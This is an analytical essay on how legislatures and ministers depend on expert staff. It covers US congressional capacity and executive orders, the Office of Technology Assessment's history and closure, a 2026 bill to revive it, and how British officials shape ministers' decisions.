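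Tax law shows what can happen when specialists lose their role in shaping legislation. For much of the period after the Second World War, members first agreed on a policy in ordinary language. Ward Hussey, the House's principal tax drafter, then questioned their staff about its consequences and alternatives before drafting the legal text. From the mid-1990s, the House tax committee required a legal text before it would consider a proposal. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* describes, using interviews by Shu-Yi Oei and Leigh Osofsky, how control over drafting then spread to more people, including outside groups. George Yin found that partisan staff also became more involved in tax legislation after 1990, while the nonpartisan tax experts increasingly just estimated revenue.

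*Congress Overwhelmed* (2020), edited by LaPira, Drutman and Kosar, includes a chapter called "Capacity for What?" The question matters because a legislature can add staff, such as press officers, without getting better at understanding estimates.

### Presidents who face a hostile Congress

Bolton and Thrower counted executive orders, which are presidents' instructions to officials on how to carry out the law, to test whether congressional capacity restrains the executive. Most orders rely on powers that Congress has granted in statutes. If Congress lacks the staff to write precise statutes, a president can use vague ones to get around opponents. With enough staff, Congress can give a president it opposes less discretion and monitor how he uses it. Bolton and Thrower therefore expected presidents facing a hostile Congress to issue more orders when its capacity was low and fewer when it was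 high.

The study compared executive orders from 1905–1944 with those from 1945–2013, leaving out ceremonial orders and allowing for differences between presidents, wars, inflation and government spending. In the earlier period, presidents issued 55 per cent more orders in years when the other party controlled at least one chamber of Congress. In the later period, they issued 10 per cent fewer in such years.

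A further test used the number of committee staff, *S*, instead of a dividing year. The estimated effect of divided government on the logarithm of the number of orders was

1.68 − 0.24 × ln(*S*)

These estimates imply that when Congress has 300 staff, about the number in 1914, presidents issue roughly 36 per cent more orders under divided government. The effect disappears at about 1,100 staff. With 2,400, close to the present number, presidents issue about 17 per cent fewer orders under divided government. The estimates also suggest that Congress still had enough staff to restrain presidents after the cuts of 1995.

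The early evidence is thin, since only six of the 40 years before 1945 had divided government. Bolton and Thrower got similar results when they replaced divided government with the ideological distance between president and Congress, which varies much more. They also had to estimate committee staff for most years before 1970 by linear interpolation between years with known figures.

A harder problem is that Congress chooses its own capacity. The 1946 law that gave committees professional staff was a bipartisan attempt to keep up with an executive that had grown enormously during the Depression and the war. A Congress determined to restrain presidents might hire staff and also write tighter laws, hold more hearings and threaten to reverse orders. Staff and restraint would then increase together even if the staff contributed little to the restraint. Another 1946 law required agencies to give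 notice and take comments before many major decisions, so staffing was not the only change that year.

*Divided Government Strategic Substitution and Presidential Unilateralism* examines orders from 1946 to 2020 and confirms that presidents issue fewer executive orders under divided government. But they become more likely to use memoranda and other directives that attract less attention, so the drop in executive orders may overstate their restraint.

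Barber, Bolton and Thrower (2019) argue in *Legislative Constraints on Executive Unilateralism in Separation of Powers Systems* that a state governor's willingness to act alone depends on whether an opposed legislature can retaliate. Governors are freer to act alone when the parties are polarised and majorities are narrow. Staff are of limited use to a legislature that lacks the votes to act on their advice.

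Sudden cuts that affect only some members give clearer evidence about staff but are rare. LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker* describes one from 1995, when the House abolished caucuses that had their own staff. The political scientist Andrew Clarke used it to estimate what the caucuses' leaders lost. This evidence is still imperfect because the Democratic leaders lost their majority at the same time.

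### Writing more detailed laws

In *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), John Huber and Charles Shipan used the length of laws to measure how much discretion those laws left officials. They reasoned that a longer law on a given subject usually leaves less discretion because it specifies more of what officials must do. They counted the words in American states' laws on Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes, and used legislators' pay as a measure of the legislature's capacity. Conflict between the legislature and the governor was associated with longer laws only where legislators were well paid. This suggests that a legislature needs both a reason to restrict officials and the capacity to write detailed laws.

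Word counts are a crude measure of control, because a long law can be full of exemptions and a short one can forbid something outright. Precise instructions can also be unwise, since officials may know better than legislators how to run a clinic. Huber and Shipan's evidence is about whether legislators can limit officials' discretion, and it doesn't show whether patients benefit when legislators do so.

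### Removing experienced legislators

Term limits come closer to an experiment, because they force legislators to leave whether or not the legislature wants to keep them. Twenty-one states adopted limits in the 1990s, mostly by popular vote, and the first took effect in 1996. Courts or legislatures later undid the limits in six states. Supporters hoped to replace career politicians with ordinary citizens, while opponents predicted that power would move to people who did not have to leave.

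John Carey, Richard Niemi, Lynda Powell and Gary Moncrief surveyed legislators in all 50 states in 2002. They found that term limits had almost no effect on what kinds of people won office, but legislators in states with limits reported more influence for governors and state agencies, and less for committee chairs and majority party leaders. Thad Kousser's *Term Limits and the Dismantling of State Legislative Professionalism* (2005) used legislative records as well as opinions, and also found that legislatures lost power to governors, particularly over budgets.

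It is less clear whether staff and lobbyists gained power. New members have more to learn from lobbyists, but lobbyists lose relationships that took years to build when experienced members leave. Long-serving staff may become the only people who remember why a law was written the way it was, unless they leave too.

Term limits were an imperfect experiment too, because voters who distrust their legislature are more likely to adopt them and may also favour a strong governor. California's 1990 term-limits measure also cut the legislature's budget by more than a third, so lost experience cannot explain all of its effects. Still, Weber would have expected the shift towards the executive, because officials keep their files and their posts when newcomers replace experienced politicians.

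### Bills that somebody else wrote

Legislators without enough staff can get a finished bill from outside. Squire cites Joshua Jansa, Eric Hansen and Virginia Gray's finding that less professional legislatures are more likely to copy bills from elsewhere, and Mary Kroeger's finding that officials play a larger part in writing bills in such legislatures. Members there may be asking the executive to draft the laws that are supposed to control it.

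Interest groups supply bills too. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which brings together businesses and conservative state legislators, distributes model bills. In a 2014 article, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez compared its internal documents with state legislation and found that legislators relied on its models most when they lacked the time and resources to write their own. In 2019, *USA Today*, *The Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity identified at least 10,000 bills that legislators had copied almost entirely from model legislation over eight years. More than 2,100 of them had become law.

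Copying can be sensible, since a small state that borrows a neighbour's well-tested law on boating safety saves money and probably gets a better law. But a legislator who cannot write a bill may also be unable to find a clause in a copied bill that protects the bill's author. The association between copying and low capacity may also partly reflect politics, since many states with small legislatures are conservative and would welcome the Council's ideas anyway.

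### Depending on one's own staff

A legislator who cannot check an agency's estimate can hire experts to do it, but may be equally unable to check their criticism. Michael Malbin raised this worry in *Unelected Representatives* (1980), after a decade in which congressional staff had grown rapidly.

Personal staff are easier to trust than officials. A member chooses them, can dismiss them and usually shares their aims. Dessein's result that it can be rational to leave decisions to an expert whose bias is small applies to them. Committee staff are less closely tied to any one member, but each party employs its own, so a member can often hear the other party's experts criticise their own party's staff.

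Staff who share a legislator's aims can still give them bad information. In 2016, Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes asked about 100 senior congressional staff what their constituents thought about issues such as gun control and climate policy. Many were badly wrong, and those who relied more on business and conservative groups for information were further off. Legislators who depend on such staff may indirectly depend on the groups that brief those staff.

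High turnover makes this worse, because inexperienced staff have to learn the subject from others. State legislatures have moved towards permanent employment. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) found that the share of staff hired only for the session fell from 37 per cent in 1979 to 15 per cent in 2021. That should help staff build knowledge, though it also makes long-serving staff harder for new members to challenge.

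### Loper Bright and the demand for precise laws

In June 2024 the Supreme Court gave Congress a new reason to want expert drafters when it ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges must decide for themselves what an ambiguous law means. Since *Chevron* (1984), courts had generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of such a law. The law in *Loper Bright* let the government place observers on fishing boats but did not make clear whether herring boats had to pay for them. Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, within constitutional limits.

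If Congress wants a particular result, it must therefore spell it out or state clearly that the agency may decide. Both require someone to anticipate the gaps. If nobody does, the decision passes from officials to judges, who on technical questions are dilettantes facing experts, like Weber's politicians. Justice Elena Kagan objected in her dissent that judges would have to settle such questions, including when a chain of amino acids counts as a protein.

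At a House hearing soon after the ruling, conservative and liberal witnesses all recommended more staff, but Congress has done little about it. In June 2025 a House subcommittee voted 6–4, along party lines, for a bill that would have cut nearly half of GAO's budget. Roll Call's *House subcommittee advances Legislative Branch spending bill* (2025) reported that Democrats called this retribution for GAO's finding that President Trump had illegally withheld funds. The cut did not happen, but GAO's budget has been flat since fiscal 2024.

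In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee proposed cutting the budget of the Government Accountability Office (GAO) by 25 per cent. Its bill would also stop GAO's head from suing over withheld funds without Congress's specific permission. *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (Heller, 2026) reports that Senate Republicans responded in November with a draft that would raise GAO's budget by nearly 6 per cent, to $860 million. That is close to the increase GAO requested, and even with the requested increase GAO would have to reduce its staff by 4.2 per cent in a year.

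## The Office of Technology Assessment and its closure in 1995

The recent proposals would shrink GAO, but in 1995 Congress closed a smaller agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, altogether. For two decades the office had advised committees on subjects such as missile defence, air pollution and electricity. Its staff worked only for Congress, so they offered members rival expertise on programmes that members otherwise knew about mainly from the officials running them.

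### Members who were not scientists

Federal spending on research grew quickly in the early 1960s, and the House science committee had to judge much of it, including the moon landing programme. Its chairman, George Miller, said in 1963 that members had to "take a great deal on faith" because they were not scientists. That August, Senator Edward Bartlett said that a committee's expert witnesses were too often the people who had thought up a programme and stood to spend the money. Both statements are in *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a history by the Congressional Research Service.

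The president's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, agreed with them. According to Kunkle's *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (1995), Wiesner told a House subcommittee that the executive was already doing more than Congress could deal with. One member of the committee, Weston Vivian, had a background in engineering, and his colleague Charles Mosher said in 1966 that seeing him question expert witnesses had been "a revelation". In 1972 Mosher told the House that its members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' experts and needed help to ask sharper questions and propose alternatives.

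Emilio Daddario, the Democrat who led the subcommittee, also wanted early warning of the harm new technology might do, particularly to the environment. Opponents saw this as regulation and called it "technology arrestment". The economist Larry Ruff told the subcommittee that nobody could work out all the effects of even past technologies, and that Congress would do better to charge polluters a fee. Daddario answered that he wanted information and had no plan to regulate every gadget. From then on, the bill's supporters put more emphasis on Congress's weakness relative to the executive branch.

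Members of Congress also worried about who would control the experts. Under the original bill, an 11-member board would choose the office's director, and the president would appoint four of the board's members. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, calculated that with the heads of two existing agencies and the director, the president could count on seven votes. The House accepted Brooks's amendment to fill the board with members of Congress, then passed the bill by 256 votes to 118. Democrats favoured it by 180 to 39, while Republicans split 76 to 79. President Nixon signed it in October 1972.

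### How an assessment worked

The final Act gave the board six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties in each chamber. The board appointed the director, who attended without a vote. A full assessment could begin only at the request of a committee chair, the board, or the director after consulting the board. A chair could also forward a request from the committee's senior minority member.

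Federal agencies had to give the office information when it asked. The board could issue subpoenas but never did. Peter Blair, a former assistant director of the office, explained in Statecraft's interview *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* that when an agency was reluctant to share data, the staff asked a board member for help, since many of them chaired powerful committees. Weber had similarly expected his right of inquiry to work mostly without being used.

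The most detailed description of the procedure is in *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner, 1984), a critique written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. A small team of permanent staff wrote each report, and contractors did much of the research. A panel of 12 to 20 scientists, engineers and representatives of industry, labour and consumers usually met three times to criticise the work. As many as 100 outsiders might comment on a draft. Each report took one to two years, ran to 200 or 300 pages and cost about $500,000. Few members of Congress read that much, so the staff also wrote one-page versions, which they called "Senator-sized summaries". By 1995 the office had produced about 750 assessments, background papers, memoranda, case studies and workshop proceedings.

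After its first assessment, the office stopped recommending policies. It described several options and the likely consequences of each, and left the choice to Congress. Choosing which consequences to study still involved value judgements. Richard Sclove later complained in a report for the Wilson Center that the office had encouraged the mistaken belief that policy analysis can be objective.

The office needed most of a decade to win the trust of members of Congress. Daddario, its first director, resigned in 1977. The board's Republican vice-chair left too, complaining that Senator Edward Kennedy dominated the office. Board members had their own aides working inside it. The second director, Russell Peterson, drew up his own list of subjects to study. The committee chairs on the board feared it would displace their requests, and he lasted about a year. John Gibbons, who took over in 1979,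 surveyed committees about their needs every year and kept the office out of party quarrels as far as he could.

### The missile defence papers

In March 1983 President Reagan called for research that would eventually end the threat from nuclear missiles. The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, became known as "Star Wars". The office commissioned the physicist Ashton Carter, who later became secretary of defence, to find out whether beam weapons in space could end that threat. Carter had full access to the executive's classified studies. According to Warner, Carter's security clearance was higher than that of any member's personal aides, so no senator could have given the task to his own staff.

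Carter (1984), in *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, explained the main difficulty in terms a layperson could follow. A missile is easiest to destroy while its engines are burning. The Soviet SS-18 burned for about five minutes, until it reached an altitude of 300 to 400 kilometres. But studies for the Pentagon had found that a missile about the size of the American MX could finish burning in less than a minute, below 90 kilometres, if it carried a quarter less payload. Some beam weapons cannot reach that far down into the atmosphere. A defence that could stop existing Soviet missiles might therefore fail against the next ones.

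Carter concluded that a perfect or near-perfect defence was too remote a prospect to be "the basis of public expectation or national policy". He gave arguments for and against less ambitious defences. They might protect American missiles from a surprise attack, for instance, but they would probably lead the Soviet Union to build defences too.

The office sent the paper to its board on 23 April 1984, and two days later Gibbons read long passages from it to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. In June the Pentagon alleged "numerous errors" and "false conclusions" and asked him to withdraw it. Gibbons asked three outside experts to review the paper and the Pentagon's criticisms. They advised him to keep it in circulation, and he did.

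A senator who knew no physics could not settle the dispute by reading both sides or by considering the experts' interests. Carter's critics at the Pentagon included the office that ran the missile defence programme. Warner objected that Gibbons's reviewers all disliked the programme, and one of them, the physicist Charles Townes, had opposed it in public. Carter had thanked another reviewer, the retired general Glenn Kent, for his help, so Kent was not fully independent.

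Warner had a stronger case on procedure. Carter's paper cost $29,700, which was $300 less than the director could spend without the board's consent. The board did not have to approve background papers, and its members received this one only the day before its release. Many readers nevertheless took it for the office's official view. The paper's main conclusion also mixed a technical forecast with advice about what should guide national policy, and the office normally left such advice to politicians.

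The paper gave members an analysis they could not have got from the Pentagon, by someone who had seen the classified studies and did not answer to the president. Larry Pressler, a Republican, and Paul Tsongas, a Democrat, had asked for it in time for the committee's hearing, where they could use it to question the administration's plans. But Congress continued to fund missile defence research, and the argument over it went on. The office published further critical assessments in 1985 and 1988. That year Senator Jesse Helms accused it of being obsessed with proving Reagan wrong.

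The office probably had more effect on questions where members had not yet taken sides. In the late 1980s, committees in both chambers were working on the Clean Air Act. Blair recalls that after an assessment came out, the office's analysts worked for both parties, estimating how a proposed clause would affect a particular state. Congress also wanted to know whether the electricity system would fail if it allowed more competition. The office answered that competition was technically possible if Congress introduced it carefully, and Congress later allowed more of it. Blair worked there and may overrate its influence, but in both examples members got answers that were not written by an agency or a company with a stake in the outcome.

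### The decision to close it

Republicans won control of both chambers of Congress in November 1994 after promising to cut the cost of government, including the cost of Congress itself. The office's budget for fiscal 1995 was $21.3 million, which speakers in the debate rounded up to $22 million. Blair puts that at about 1 per cent of what Congress spent on itself and its agencies.

Accounts put the staff at either 143 or about 190. The lower figure was the legal limit on permanent employees. The government's budget documents listed exactly 143 from 1985 to 1991, then 193 in 1992, probably because the totals began to include contractors. For 1984, Warner counted about 145 permanent staff and 50 to 60 temporary ones, which fits this explanation.

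Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee on Congress's own budget, gave duplication as the main reason for closing the office. He said that GAO and the Congressional Research Service both employed scientists and could take over any work that was still necessary. He also admitted that the office had "done a good job". Senator Daniel Inouye replied that GAO was staffed by auditors and accountants, that the Research Service was busy answering members' requests, and that both were likely to face cuts of their own. Mosher had answered the same objection in 1972 by pointing out that GAO examined programmes after the event, whereas the new office would look ahead.

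The complaint about slowness was stronger. Each Congress lasts two years, so an assessment that took 18 months could easily arrive after the vote. Robert Walker, who chaired the House science committee in 1995, later said this happened too often. The staff gave committees briefings and memoranda while assessments were under way, but even Blair counts lateness among the reasons for the closure.

Some Republicans also thought the office was biased. Its board was evenly balanced, but Democrats had controlled the House, and so chaired its committees, for the office's whole existence. An honest assessment could still look partisan if only Democrats had asked for it. Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker, described the office's staff as mostly liberal Democrats and argued that members could talk to scientists directly. Blair answers that members hear from plenty of scientists but cannot tell which to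 believe, so they need an independent person to check what they are told, as a house inspector checks a seller's claims.

Some Republicans wanted to preserve the office's work. Amo Houghton proposed moving most of its money and analysts to the Congressional Research Service, with a budget of $15 million and 50 fewer jobs. Henry Hyde, another Republican, argued that good scientific advice could save far more than it cost. The Senate Appropriations Committee objected that the two bodies worked so differently that a merger would damage the Research Service, and the final law did not include the transfer. On 27 July 1995, negotiators from the two chambers decided to close the office, Sternberg reported in *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters*. Congress gave it $3.6 million to close down, and its funding ended in February 1996.

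### Respected, but easy to do without

In *The Death of an Agency*, the political scientist Bruce Bimber (1998) asked why Congress, which rarely abolishes agencies, chose this one. He concluded that the office attracted attention because it was tiny, little known and had no constituency. The new majority wanted to look careful with money, but powerful groups protected the larger programmes. GAO lost many more jobs in those years than the office had ever had, but closing the office let members say they had abolished a whole agency.

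The office's neutrality left it with few defenders. Gibbons had won respect from both parties by avoiding positions that either could resent, so neither had a particular reason to fight for the office. Kunkle, writing shortly before the closure, saw that an office avoiding controversy to look unbiased risked going unnoticed. The office had also come to resemble the Congressional Research Service, which made the charge of duplication more plausible. The members who valued it most were committee leaders, many of whom lost their positions in the 1994 election, and newcomers often did not know what the office was.

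*The Political Economy of Expertise* (Cato Unbound, 2019) suggests that a less neutral office might have survived with one party's support. That seems unlikely in 1995, because an office allied with the Democrats would have been an even more attractive target. Congress kept the Congressional Budget Office, which also avoids recommending policies, so neutrality alone does not explain the closure. Congress needs the budget office's cost estimates for its ordinary work on bills, but it could pass a law on air pollution without a technology assessment. Bimber similarly noted that the technology office had a less formal place in policymaking than the other support agencies.

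Congress abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, which had few enemies, but failed to abolish the National Endowment for the Arts, which had many and had provoked years of public controversy. *Policy Networks and the US Congressional Efforts to Terminate* (2012) compares the endowment with the technology office and two transport regulators that Congress also abolished. Its explanation is that an active network of supporters helps an agency resist.

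### What came afterwards

Congress at first asked the National Academies, the country's leading scientific societies, for more advice, but its requests soon fell back to their earlier level. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, thought the Academies were a poor substitute for the Office of Technology Assessment because they usually try to agree on what Congress should do, while many members of Congress would rather have a trustworthy list of options.

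In 2002 GAO carried out a trial assessment of technology for identifying travellers at the border by their physical features. By April 2020 it had published 16 assessments, fewer than one a year, compared with the 15 to 20 a year that the old office was completing in 1984. The comparison is somewhat unfair because GAO also does other technical work. In 2019 it created a science and technology unit with 49 staff and plans for up to 140. Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) suggested that the unit would grow if committees came to rely on it. Blair says that the unit has not reproduced the old office's peer review or its access to outside experts. The unit would be harder to abolish as a symbolic gesture than a separate agency, but a large cut to GAO could still affect it.

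Congress also commissioned a review from the National Academy of Public Administration, which reported in October 2019. The reviewers recommended strengthening GAO and the Research Service and appointing a congressional science adviser to help committees recruit specialists. They neither evaluated nor recommended reviving the old office. Michael McCord, one of the reviewers, told Congress it would be wrong to conclude that they thought revival was a terrible idea. They doubted it would have lasting support, since Congress had declined to do it for nearly 25 years.

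The reviewers also worried that Congress might not be able to use more advice, because committee staff had shrunk so much. A Harvard study that year called Congress "one of the most advised bodies in the world" and found that the main problem was that members receive more advice than they can absorb. A new office would have to write for people with very little time.

### The bill of October 2026

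Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so it could restart the office just by funding it. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left the money out. On 29 October 2026 four House Democrats, led by Mark Takano of California, and one Republican, Jay Obernolte, introduced a bill to rebuild it as the Congressional Office of Technology. Takano said that Congress could not "continue flying blind into the future" in the announcement, U.S. Representative Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026).

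The new office would have to answer questions within two weeks, and it would coordinate with GAO and the Research Service to avoid repeating their work. It could employ scientists and engineers on leave from universities or companies for up to a year. Will (2026) reported in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* that the bill does not specify any funding. The most recent funding request was for $6 million, less than a fifth of the old office's last full budget in 2019 prices.

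These terms answer some of the old complaints but create other problems. A two-week deadline deals with slowness, but it also pushes the office away from the long assessments that justified a separate agency and towards short answers, which the Research Service already provides and AI tools can now draft in minutes. Kunkle saw the same risk in 1995, when Walker demanded quicker studies. Staff on loan bring current knowledge, but an engineer on leave from an AI company may be reluctant to criticise an employer she will soon return to. Congress had that problem before 1946 with the experts it borrowed from government departments.

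Supporters of such an office argue that Congress is worse off without one. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) describes AI companies' lobbyists taking draft bills around Congress. One bill would let the government block an AI model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. A legislator without independent advice would struggle to judge whether that threshold was sensible.

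The Federation of American Scientists supports reviving the office but warns that money and a law will not be enough. Its *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) attributes the 1995 closure to a lack of demand, because too few members of Congress ever used the office. It says members trusted the office's work but seldom found it relevant to what they had to decide that week. This agrees with Blair's recollection that the office's support came from committees and hardly extended to other members.

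But the low demand was partly a result of the office's design. Ordinary members could ask for a briefing or a background paper, but the Act did not let them order a full assessment. Mosher had defended that limit in 1972 because the studies would be large and concern decisions before a committee. Opening the office to all 535 members of Congress would give it more supporters but spread a small staff over many minor questions.

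The bill had only just been introduced when Will reported on it on 2 November. Similar bills in earlier Congresses did not advance. Unless both chambers pass this one before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Parliaments that kept such offices

The closure shows that an expert office can be widely respected and still lose its funding. How much Congress lost is unclear, because House committees also lost staff that year, and later mistakes in technology law could have come from either cut or from neither. Several European parliaments have kept their neutral advisers, so the closure does not prove that legislatures will always abandon them.

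Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology opened in 1989, partly on the American model. Outside donors funded it at first. Parliament took over the funding in the 1990s and made the office permanent in 2001. It is best known for briefings of about four pages. Germany's Bundestag has had an Office of Technology Assessment since 1990. A research institute in Karlsruhe runs it under contract, and the Bundestag's research committee chooses the subjects, normally by agreement between the parties.

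Both offices avoided weaknesses that hurt the American one. The British office works quickly and serves ordinary members as well as committees. The German one still produces long studies, but the parties share responsibility for commissioning them. Both offices also serve parliaments whose majorities protect the government and so have less use than Congress for experts who contradict it. The European offices may have lasted partly because they seldom challenged a government as directly as Carter's paper did.

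Some European offices closed too. The Danish Board of Technology was known internationally for asking panels of ordinary citizens to question experts and write their own conclusions, which is close to what Sclove wanted in the United States. Denmark nevertheless abolished it as a public body in 2012, and it now operates as an independent foundation.

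## Ministers, permanent officials and special advisers in Westminster government

The British and German parliamentary offices advise legislators. But in a Westminster system, which Canada, Australia and New Zealand took over from Britain, ministers have more to decide than other politicians. They sit in parliament, answer there for their departments and usually move on after a year or two. Most of their advice comes from officials who may have served earlier ministers from the other party.

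### An official who serves every party

Until the middle of the nineteenth century, British politicians filled many government posts with people they wanted to reward. In an 1854 report, Stafford Northcote and Charles Trevelyan proposed selecting officials by competitive examination and promoting them on merit. They wanted permanent officials who were subordinate to ministers but had enough independence and experience to "advise, assist, and, to some extent, influence" them. Most departments adopted open competition from 1870.

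The result was a kind of bargain. Officials keep their political opinions private and stay in their jobs when the government changes, while ministers take the credit and the blame. In 1954 the home secretary, David Maxwell Fyfe, said that a minister must defend an official who carried out the minister's orders and accept responsibility for an official's minor mistakes. A minister need not defend serious misconduct that he knew nothing about, he said, but must still explain to Parliament what happened.

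Ministers seldom resign over what their officials do. The Institute for Government's *Whitehall Monitor 2026* (2026) counts 11 ministers who resigned outside reshuffles between the July 2024 election and mid-January 2026. Five left for retirement, health or other personal reasons, two over policy and four over their own conduct.

Senior officials have recently looked less secure. Prime Minister Keir Starmer removed the head of the civil service, Chris Wormald, in February 2026 and the most senior Foreign Office official, Olly Robbins, in April. Markson (2026) reported in *Curiosity and ‘crazy’ pay incentives* that Gus O'Donnell, a former head of the civil service, had warned of one of the worst crises in relations between ministers and officials in modern times. Wormald's successor, Antonia Romeo, told MPs that she saw no particular tension. Even so, an official who can lose a job by displeasing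 the prime minister has a reason to give agreeable advice.

### One submission from start to finish

A submission is the paper, usually a few pages long, in which officials ask a minister for a decision. Suppose a £100 million grant for rural buses runs out on 31 March and a junior transport minister has to decide what happens next. An official who took over the subject eight months ago starts work in October with five options. He drops one because the Treasury will not pay for it. Another would let councils run their own buses, but that needs a new law, and he drops it because a speech by the minister suggested that she wanted quick results. Three options remain:

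- renew the whole grant for £100 million, which would support 40 million journeys
- spend £60 million on the worst-served areas, which would support 30 million journeys
- let the grant end

The official recommends spending £60 million. He lists that option between one that would annoy the Treasury and one that would leave villages without a bus, so it looks moderate. His choice of figures also influences the minister. The full grant costs £2.50 a journey and the smaller one £2, which makes them look close. But the extra £40 million buys only 10 million more journeys, at £4 each. Although all three figures are correct, a minister who sees only the averages might renew the full grant, and probably would not if she also saw the £4 figure.

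The paper reaches her private office, the small team that manages her diary and papers, on a Thursday in February. The official asks for an answer by Monday because bus companies need notice before they cut routes. The deadline is real, but it is tight partly because the official spent four months on the paper. The minister has 20 other submissions to read that weekend. She could ask for more work, but the buses might stop, so she chooses the £60 million.

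The minister could have chosen any of the three options, but her officials had already ruled out council-run buses without her. She will not learn that they considered the idea unless she asks which options they rejected and why.

She could also have intervened earlier. In its letter *DAO 03/25 Guidance on Government investment and strategic support*, the Treasury tells departments' most senior officials to judge value for money against ministers' objectives. If ministers want to put a facility in a particular area, for example, the shortlist must reflect that. If she had announced in October that no village should lose its last bus, she would have received a different paper in February.

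### Obstruction or guesswork

The official left the option of council-run buses out of the paper because he guessed that the minister would not want it. The paper would have looked the same if his reason had been his own dislike of the option.

Richard Crossman, who became housing minister in October 1964, often suspected his officials of getting their own way. In his diaries, published from 1975 after the government had tried to block them in court, he compared his office to a padded cell and his staff to nurses, except that they kept saying "Yes, Minister!" They told him that if he moved any paper from his in-tray to his out-tray unmarked, they would deal with it. His permanent secretary, Evelyn Sharp, had run the ministry since 1955. In his first days, Crossman accepted a decision to give the ministry's planning powers to a new ministry, but Sharp fought to reverse it and won.

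The BBC comedy *Yes Minister*, which began in 1980, drew on the diaries. Its permanent secretary, Sir Humphrey Appleby, uses delay, flattery and impenetrable sentences to stop his minister from changing anything.

Page and Jenkins (2005), in *Policy bureaucracy*, found very different officials lower in the hierarchy. They interviewed 140 civil servants, mostly middle-ranking officials who prepare policy long before it reaches a minister. These officials had broad instructions that left much to their own interpretation, but they kept looking for clues to what the minister wanted and sought approval at each important stage. Page and Jenkins call this "invited authority". The officials had learned that a proposal without a minister's backing would not survive objections from other departments.

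Few of these officials were long-term specialists in a subject, either. They knew how to get a policy through government and picked up the rest as they needed it, which Page and Jenkins call "improvised expertise". Weber's official gains power from years in a narrow field, whereas these officials changed jobs fairly often, and some relied on outside experts for the technical substance.

In a review of *Policy Bureaucracy*, the political scientist Paul 't Hart (2006) broadly accepted this picture, partly because of his own research in Dutch ministries, but found it "too good to be true". He pointed out that the study relied on 20-minute interviews with the officials themselves, who could easily leave out anything awkward. Page and Jenkins did not ask the officials' superiors or outside contacts for their view. Readers also learn little about what officials do when their minister is weak, or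 when they think the minister is wrong.

Crossman's evidence is one-sided too, since it comes from a single minister who had strong theories about the constitution before he took office. The two accounts also concern officials of different ranks. A permanent secretary like Sharp had the standing to fight over her ministry's powers, whereas an official writing a paper on buses mainly wants somebody to approve it. For everyday policy, Page and Jenkins are probably the better guide. In their account, a minister has less to fear from sabotage but still depends on her officials if she cannot see where they have guessed.

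Ministers still complain of resistance. Starmer said in December 2024 that too many people in Whitehall were comfortable in "the tepid bath of managed decline". Al Carns, who resigned as a minister in June 2026, wrote that decisions that should take days took months, and that people who knew the truth were not always rewarded for telling it. But departments can be slow even when nobody disobeys. Romeo attributed some of the delay to disagreements between departments, which have different aims and need a single decision.

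HM Treasury's *The Simplification and Agency of Government* (2026), a letter to all ministers, also blames procedure. It tells ministers to hold formal consultations only where the law or fairness requires one, or where they see a good case for it. It also allows them to proceed despite a high legal risk if there is a tenable legal argument. These changes give officials and lawyers fewer reasons to delay a decision. They could also deprive ministers of information, because consultation replies are among the few facts reaching a department that no official has chosen. A reply from a bus company, for example, might have pointed out the £4. The letter favours involving people earlier and more directly, which could make up for the loss if departments do it.

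### How long ministers stay

Ministers would be better at questioning officials if they had more time to learn. Since 1997 the average cabinet minister has spent less than two years in a post, according to the Institute for Government. Smart Thinking, a website that summarises think tanks' work, gives an average of one year and three months for secretaries of state who started after the 2016 Brexit referendum. A few very short appointments lower that average, such as Michelle Donelan's two days as education secretary in 2022. Even so, a three-year computer project would typically have two or three secretaries of state. The institute's *Government reshuffles*, published in 2020, found that British secretaries of state stayed in post almost a year less than their German counterparts.

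Starmer's reshuffle in September 2025 moved or removed 13 of the 27 ministers who attended cabinet, the most in any prime minister's first reshuffle since at least 1979. The Department for Business and Trade lost all its ministers. Shabana Mahmood became the tenth home secretary in ten years. Of the 93 ministers in the House of Commons, 32 had been in Parliament only since 2024.

Ten months later Andy Burnham replaced Starmer and appointed a new government. By the end of his first week 82 ministers had new roles, and 13 of the 22 full members of the cabinet were in new posts, according to the Institute for Government's *Six things we learned from Andy Burnham’s government formation*. But Mahmood stayed at the Home Office, and the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs Universal Credit, kept six of its seven ministers.

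Simon Hoare, who chairs the House of Commons committee that examines the civil service, told Romeo in June 2026 that new ministers of all parties often have little experience of managing anything (Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, *The work of the Cabinet Office*, 2026). He said prime ministers have to balance the wings of their party, so people end up in jobs that do not suit them. Romeo replied that a planned national school of government could train ministers if the prime minister wanted it to, but she declined to say whether she would advise him to use it that way.

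### Officials who move on too

Weber assumed that the official had seen many ministers come and go. Sharp had run her department for nine years when Crossman arrived. By contrast, 12 changes of permanent secretary between July 2024 and January 2026 left more than half of departments with a new one. In five departments, the secretary of state had started in September 2025 and the permanent secretary after the 2024 election.

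Turnover is also considerable lower down. In 2023/24, 12.7 per cent of staff left the civil service or moved between departments, according to the Institute for Government. At that rate, about a third of a department's staff would have left after three years if departures were spread evenly. The Department of Health and Social Care lost more than half of its staff in 2022/23, as people who had joined during the pandemic left.

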